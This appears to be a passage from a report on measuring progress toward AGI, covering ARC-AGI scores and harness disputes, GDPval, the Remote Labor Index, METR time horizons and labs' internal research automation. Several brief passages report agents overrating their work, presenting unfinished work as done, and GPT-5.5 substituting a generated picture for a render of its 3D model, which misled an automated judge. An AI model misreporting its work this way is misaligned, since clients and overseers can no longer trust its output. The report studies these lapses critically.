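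Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of at most 30 by 30 squares, in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives examples such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest structure.

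A made-up puzzle could combine those two rules. In the first pair, the "before" grid has a red shape of seven squares on the left, a blue shape of three in the middle and a single green square on the right. In the "after" grid, only the red shape remains, and it has moved straight down to the bottom edge. The rule could be to keep the red shape, the leftmost shape or the largest one. In the second pair, a red shape of two squares on the left disappears, and a yellow shape of nine squares on the right stays and drops. Only keeping the largest shape fits both pairs. The new grid has two smaller shapes and one of eight squares in orange, which appeared in neither example. The solver should delete the smaller shapes and slide the orange one down without turning it.

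People spend about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Solving one helps little with the next because each puzzle has a different rule.

### From o3 to ARC-AGI-2

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that 913 teams entered the test's first public contest in 2020. The winner solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years, pretraining far larger language models improved AI at almost everything else, but pretraining alone barely raised their scores on this test.

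OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better in December 2024, scoring 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI within a budget of $10,000 and 87.5 percent with much more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, called the result a "genuine breakthrough" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* and concluded that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered.

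ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps, so people needed about five minutes for each puzzle. At first, o3 scored about 3 percent, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 95 percent.

Some of that progress probably came from training on similar puzzles, which Chollet distinguishes from the ability to learn new tasks. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers without saying which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. The foundation took this as strong evidence that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also pointed out that a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, whether or not anyone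 had done so deliberately.

Researchers at Cognizant trained a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on ARC data alone. After about four hours on a single chip, including the time to generate its answers, it solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. It solved only about 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. A specialised system can therefore score highly on the older test, though this does not show that o3 reached its score in the same way.

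### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. An AI model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover how they behave.

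The player therefore has to explore, work out how the game works, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds, and later levels combine rules learned earlier. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes do not help. The designers also avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, which they made harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

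ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a human baseline by the player's number of moves and squaring the result. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who finished that level. If the baseline is 20 moves, a model that takes 20 gets full marks, one that takes 40 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 80 gets about 6 percent. The testers stop the model at 100 moves, five times the baseline. A model that beats the baseline earns a small bonus.

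Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. A player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40 percent.

The score counts only a model's moves, not how long it thinks between them. It therefore covers just one part of Chollet's fraction, the experience a system needs inside the game, and leaves out how much the system learned in training. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage from training by making the games unfamiliar, which works only as long as developers cannot train on close copies.

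### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly and then very fast. When the benchmark launched, the best model scored 0.5 percent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent. In early September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two record results on 55 private games, 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9 percent score and put the change of harness in a footnote. At Astra's launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived.

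The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. The standard harness discards Astra's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes Astra includes in its reply. OpenAI's settings keep the private reasoning and condense the record when it grows too long. For example, if Astra works out on move 12 that a key turns a bar only when the bar touches a wall, with the standard harness it has to work this out again on move 13 unless it wrote it down.

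In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that tests discarding a model's reasoning are unrepresentative, because it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. People playing the benchmark's games also remember what they were thinking a move ago. On the public games, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

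Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness built specifically for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them and testers reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal.

The foundation had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had earlier built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0 with or without it. Most of the success evidently came from a strategy that people had supplied, and that strategy did not carry over to the last game. OpenAI's settings contain no such strategy, so this objection does not apply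 to them.

ARC Prize has better arguments for its standard harness. The harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to succeed by deciding for itself what to write down. Outsiders can also read the model's notes, but not the reasoning that OpenAI's settings preserve.

Astra's scores with OpenAI's settings are the better evidence of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game. They ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 percent across all six levels of reasoning effort, while its scores with the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. Astra could evidently work out the games, but lost most of its marks when it had to rely on its notes. The standard-harness scores are more useful for comparing companies and for predicting how Astra would do on a job that requires it to keep good notes for itself. Neither set of scores shows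 whether Astra would retain anything it learned after the game ended.

With OpenAI's settings and maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used about half as many moves on average. ARC Prize had predicted that models would need many more moves than people even when they won. Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand on the positions of objects, the rules and the next steps.

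The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Other companies' results

Other companies caught up on the test within about two months. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5 percent in October, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports how several of these models did with the standard harness.

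| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes the ranking. OpenAI has the highest score overall, but Anthropic leads when every model has to rely on its own notes.

The skill is still rare among smaller and cheaper models, even those that do well on the older puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 percent and 5.8 percent on the same tests. Inferring a rule from prepared examples is evidently much easier for these models than finding out what to do by acting.

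It is less certain how much practice on similar games helped the leading models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, but Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. These results predate Astra, which might do better.

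Another reason for caution is that preparing for a contest's format can evidently earn a good part of the score, even when the individual games are new. Entrants in ARC Prize's 2026 contest can build systems specifically for the games, and the winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.6 percent without an internet connection. The same team won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.6 percent, using a small network that learned which actions would change the picture.

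### Why the average person does not score 100 percent

ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, which is compatible with OpenAI's estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, about ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. "100 percent solvable" therefore means only that at least some people can finish each game. In the foundation's records for the 25 public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

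An average score can be higher than 42 percent because players who do not finish still earn marks. Four players completed eight of the nine levels in that hard game, and each would score 80 percent if they matched the baseline on those levels. But players who finish can lose marks by using too many moves. OpenAI based its 48 percent on the foundation's game records but did not publish the calculation.

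A full score therefore requires better than average human performance, because a player must finish every game and keep up with the typical successful player on each level. The forum commenter momom2 calls the original comparison of "100% human-solvable" with "<1% AI solved" close to p-hacking, which means choosing a method because it gives a striking result. The complaint is fair, since 48 percent is a better estimate for an ordinary tester than 100, but the gap in March was still very large.

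The same correction makes Astra's result more impressive. Even its 62.7 percent score is above OpenAI's estimate of the human average, which comes from the public games. Those games are easier than the private ones Astra played.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games follow fixed rules, have definite goals and fit on a small grid, whereas many real tasks have no clear end and change while someone is working on them. For example, a new manager of a failing restaurant has to decide what success would mean and work with suppliers and staff who react to her decisions, which she can't undo.

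ARC Prize still uses Chollet's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Chollet reviewed the foundation's report on Astra before publication. When ARC Prize released its human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The best models have since closed the gap with people on these games.

The ARC Prize Foundation reasonably treats failure as stronger evidence than success. If untrained people can learn a game and a machine cannot, the machine lacks something that people have, but a machine that learns the game may still be unable to learn other things. However, the foundation writes new tests as models pass the old ones, so a critic could say that no result would ever satisfy it. The foundation answers that each test is meant to find whatever gap remains between AI and people, and that AGI will have arrived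 when there is no gap left.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as using known ones. The test will still measure a gap between AI and ordinary human learning if untrained people can do those tasks, but it will be closer to Hassabis's stricter standard for AGI if only unusually inventive people can.

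## How much of people's paid work can AI do?

In a large sample of real freelance work, the best AI system now completes about two in five projects at least as well as the professional who originally did them. In October 2025, the best system did so for one in forty. AI does better on shorter office tasks that come with full instructions. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so these results test that definition more directly than puzzles or games do. However, the results cover only work that people do on a computer and mostly alone.

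### Office tasks from 44 occupations

GDPval is OpenAI's own test of paid work, and professionals based its tasks on work they had done in their jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers occupations from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighting each task by its relevance, importance and frequency. This gave them 44 occupations, from lawyers to registered nurses, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

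The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

To score a model, someone else from the same occupation reads the request and picks the better of two pieces of work, one by the model and one by a professional, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. Graders could sometimes guess which work was the model's, since models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

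Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, matching or beating the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. GPT-5 did so in about 39 percent and the older GPT-4o in 12.5 percent. OpenAI has since announced scores of 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

When other professionals reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost in comparisons, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29 percent of the losing entries as bad or worse. This included about 3 percent rated "catastrophic", meaning that using them could do real harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis. Across all tasks, including those GPT-5 did not lose, nearly two in every 100 results were catastrophic.

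GDPval tasks are easier than the same tasks at work in one respect, because the request contains everything the model needs and the model answers only once. At work, an accountant reconciling a supplier's account may know that this supplier tends to send the same invoice twice, or may have to phone someone to find out. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this difference by cutting the requests to 42 percent of their original length, removing details such as where in a file to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's proprietary software, handling personal data or drawing on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

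### Real freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on whole projects. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. All but ten of the projects are private, to keep them out of AI training data.

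Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI passes if most of them judge that its work meets the brief as well as the professional's did, and that a reasonable client would accept it. The AI gets no partial credit for a nearly finished project.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects, compared with 1.7 percent for GPT-5 and 0.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The projects Manus succeeded on paid less than average, so they were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in nearly half of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in more than a third, and corrupted files in more than one in six. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

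Scores then rose quickly. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 464* that the first large jump, to about 16 percent, came in July 2026. The newest results come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Reported | System | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
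| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

OpenAI's best result is Astra's 20.8 percent. Google's current standing is unknown. Anthropic gives no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the latest Google model on the chart in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is Gemini 3 Pro, with 1.25 percent. Gemini 3 Pro is a year old, and other companies' scores have risen so much since then that its score is weak evidence of how well Gemini 4 would do.

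Better harnesses account for some of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it. The Center did not measure the effect of these changes separately from that of the models. The changes can't explain the whole rise, though, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored more than twice the 17.9 percent of the previous version, Fable 5.1.

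Human evaluators are still necessary. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not rendered from the model. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice the mismatch, but an automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety was poor at operating the software. It passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human evaluators.

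Human evaluators can also miss faults. Those in the original study spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, enough to notice a truncated video but perhaps not an error in a long data analysis. As AI work improves, its remaining faults will be harder to see, and Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to disagree more often.

### Why the two scores differ so much

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on about 39 percent of GDPval's tasks but 1.7 percent of the freelance projects. Both tests count a tie as a success, so the scoring rule alone does not explain the difference.

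Task length may not explain why models do worse on freelance projects than on GDPval, even though the average freelance project takes about four times as long. GDPval scores fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on freelance projects that had taken people longer. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

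The kind of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, where language models are strong. Freelance projects include far more 3D design, video and sound, and a worker has to look at or listen to the result to judge it. Models had trouble with this even on GDPval, where stray black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDF files. Telling GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them removed the squares. Together with other changes to its instructions, this raised its win rate by five percentage points.

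Whole projects also have more parts that can go wrong. If a client needs five things and an agent gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 33 percent of the time. A person could still get a lot of good work from the same agent by using it for one part at a time, which is why Mazeika and colleagues see GDPval as better evidence that AI can assist workers than that it can replace them.

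A similar gap appears with OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. The agent sees the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard to carry out instructions in ordinary software, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet, and a program checks the result. On part of OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic reports 89.3 percent for Fable 5.2, 81.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5 for Astra. Astra can carry out about four in five of these instructions but only one in five freelance projects. It may be able to find every command in a drawing program and still produce a drawing no client would buy. Scores are also lower on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9 percent, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4.

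### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals, most with several years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, to attempt the tasks. It usually sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The AI system then attempts each task six times.

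Next, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In one form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so doubling a task's length from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from ten hours to twenty. A program finds the values of h and b that best fit the results.

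Suppose a system has an h of 4 hours and a b of 1. On a four-hour task, t ÷ h is 1 and the chance of success is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 percent, which is why h is the time horizon. On an eight-hour task the chance is 1 ÷ 3, or 33 percent, and on a one-hour task it is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent. An employer who could accept one failure in five would have to limit this system to tasks of an hour or less. Accepting only one failure in a hundred would lower the limit to about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish horizons for 99 percent reliability, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and even a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

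A 50 percent success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon has grown from about four minutes for GPT-4 (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) to about 110 minutes for o3. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so it added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach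 up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year, so another year would take the longest to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The growth rate of AI models' time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under every method tried for handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, which would put the true figure for today's best models anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

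How much the trend applies outside software is also uncertain. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with definite instructions and automatic scoring, and that its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. A long-serving engineer might do a "27-hour" task in far less time. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of the tasks penalize mistakes and none involve working with or against others.

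The November update partly answers these criticisms. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure does not apply to those tasks. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

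Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies show much shorter time horizons on real work. For example, OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

A more basic problem is that a time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for the system. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate horizons for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but gave up when it did not find this pattern. A horizon of 27 hours is therefore good evidence about software work, but it cannot be converted into a share of all paid work and is a poor guide to whether the same model could do a different kind of job, such as editing a wedding video.

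### What employers and workers have seen so far

A model can do a task almost instantly and still save little time, because someone has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews what it produces and does the work from scratch if it is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

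Here w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. A GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, which made it 90 times faster than the professional. But with w at 39 percent, the professional would have to redo the other 61 percent of tasks, which adds an average of 246 minutes per task. The expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. By the same calculation, GPT-4o would have slowed the work down.

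On these figures, a model saves time only when its work is good enough on more than about 28 percent of tasks. Even a perfect model would make the work no more than 3.6 times faster if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. To save more time, people would have to check faster or trust the model enough to skip the checks. The calculation doesn't account for catastrophic mistakes that nobody catches.

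The price of running the model also matters on longer projects. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and half of the projects had originally cost less than $200. If every attempt used the full budget and 15.8 percent succeeded, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the freelancers' average price of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each would cost about $363. A client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

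Trials with real workers show that AI can save less time than people think. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them faster. In a second trial with newer tools, which METR published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, though the uncertainty range was from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR suspected that the true saving was larger, because many programmers were by then unwilling to do some tasks without AI, and those tasks never entered the trial.

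Effects on employment are harder to detect. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied American payroll records and reported in August 2025 that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other work. Older workers had seen no such decline. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but they found some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

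These studies are too early to show the effects of systems that can complete a fifth or two fifths of freelance projects. Even up-to-date figures might lag behind what AI can do. Electricity and computers, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, took years or decades to spread through the economy. Small effects on employment are therefore only weak evidence that no system meets the Charter's definition.

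### Is this "most economically valuable work"?

The freelance results come closest to measuring whether AI can do a whole piece of paid work, and the best system fails at more than half of the projects. Another freelancer given the same brief would also fail sometimes, because the standard is the original professional's work. But the Charter requires a system to outperform people, and the 41.3 percent includes projects on which Fable 5.2 only equalled the professional.

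GDPval gives more support to the claim that AI already does most valuable work, but it covers less of the economy than its name suggests. People in its 44 occupations earn less than a third of all American wages, and up to 40 percent of the work in any of those occupations may not be digital. A model could beat nurses on every nursing task in the test, which might include writing a care plan, without being able to change a dressing or notice that a patient has turned pale. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes any physical work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a test of robot control, compared with 29.8 percent for Astra, but the robots were simulated.

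The Charter leaves open whether physical work counts. If it does, an AI system that cannot build, clean, cook, drive or nurse would have to be extremely good at all other work to qualify as AGI. If only computer work counts, current systems are much closer.

A high score on separate tasks would not show that AI can do a whole job. Suppose a bookkeeper has 20 regular tasks and an AI system can do 18 of them better than she can. The other two are persuading a late customer to pay and deciding whether an odd invoice is a mistake or a fraud. By a count of tasks, the system outperforms her at 90 percent of her work. Her employer still needs someone for the other two, and if doing them well requires having kept the books, the system may save the employer much less than 90 percent of her salary. But if one person can do those two tasks for ten firms, nine of the firms' ten bookkeepers could lose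 their jobs, even though the system cannot do everything any of them did.

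## What do the laboratories measure inside their own research?

AI companies can count what their systems contribute to AI research, because the work happens on their own computers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published such counts since September 2026. Their staff rely heavily on agents, and OpenAI's agents finish a growing share of the tasks people give them. There is weaker evidence that research as a whole has become faster. OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and wants the industry to base limits on it.

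### The automated research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern, based on its own measurements. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that works under human direction and can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It did not specify a required success rate, so a system that finished one in five three-day tasks would arguably qualify.

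By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. These figures measure how long agents run, not what they achieve, so an agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds more to the total than one that fixes a serious bug in ten minutes.

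OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed by using another AI system to classify the outcomes of their tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. That is compatible with working "under human direction", but the intern is less independent than the word "automated" suggests.

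OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks included 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 uncertain outcomes, the published success rate would be 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

Some of the more convincing evidence is informal. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where those questions now go. Agents have evidently replaced some of the help colleagues used to give.

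### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI published new figures on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rate depends on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Researchers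 told OpenAI that work an agent presents as finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices may have changed since March. OpenAI acknowledges that this could explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If researchers have learned which tasks suit an agent, its success rate would rise even if the agent had not improved. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder problems, which would lower its success rate.

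Naam found that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests. These short times are compatible with a 46 percent success rate on much longer tasks because, as with METR's time horizons, requiring higher reliability makes the task length much shorter. A 46 percent success rate may be enough for a researcher who can easily recognise a good result.

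### Why automating half the work at most doubles the pace

Neither heavy use nor a high success rate shows how much research has sped up. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours* reports that agent output for a typical OpenAI research employee had risen 124-fold since December, but this does not mean that the company makes discoveries 124 times as fast.

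Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researcher spends five weeks writing code and monitoring training runs, and five deciding what to try, waiting for chips and working out what the results mean. If agents did all the coding and monitoring instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so her pace would at most double. If they did that work five times faster, it would take one week and the whole project six, so her pace would rise by only two thirds.

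Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents speed up, and s is how many times faster they make it. The overall speed-up cannot exceed 2 if p is one half, however large s becomes, but it can approach 10 if p is nine tenths, so the last tasks to be automated matter most.

The 46 percent from OpenAI's November report is a success rate for tasks of one length, among those that researchers chose to hand over, so it can't be used as p. The law also assumes that the project stays the same. With agents, the researcher might run three projects at once, or try twenty variants of an idea instead of two. That could raise her output by more than the formula allows, but only if she has the computing power. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove others.

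### What AlphaEvolve has sped up

Google DeepMind has measured a case of the same arithmetic with AlphaEvolve, a system announced in May 2025 that improves computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores the promising ones and feeds them back to the models as a starting point for the next round.

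AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, an operation that Gemini's training repeats constantly. This made the operation 23 percent faster but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 percent, which implies that the operation had taken up roughly a twentieth of that time. The system also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it simplified an arithmetic circuit, a change that Google adopted for an upcoming version of its TPU chips.

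Cutting one percent from a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips saves a lot of money and leaves more computing power for the next model. But AlphaEvolve needs a program to score every attempt. A computer can time a multiplication in a fraction of a second, while judging a new idea for training may take weeks and a large share of the laboratory's chips.

Google now uses its general models for similar work. Business Today reports that Gemini 4 Argon found improvements in the software that monitors Google's data centres, which freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports the company's claim that engineers and agents finished a complicated code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Such gains are real, but the sixfold speedup comes from a single job with a definite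 end.

### Has research become faster?

In its safety report on Argon, Google DeepMind concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development as of October, though it also finds that some components are becoming automated.

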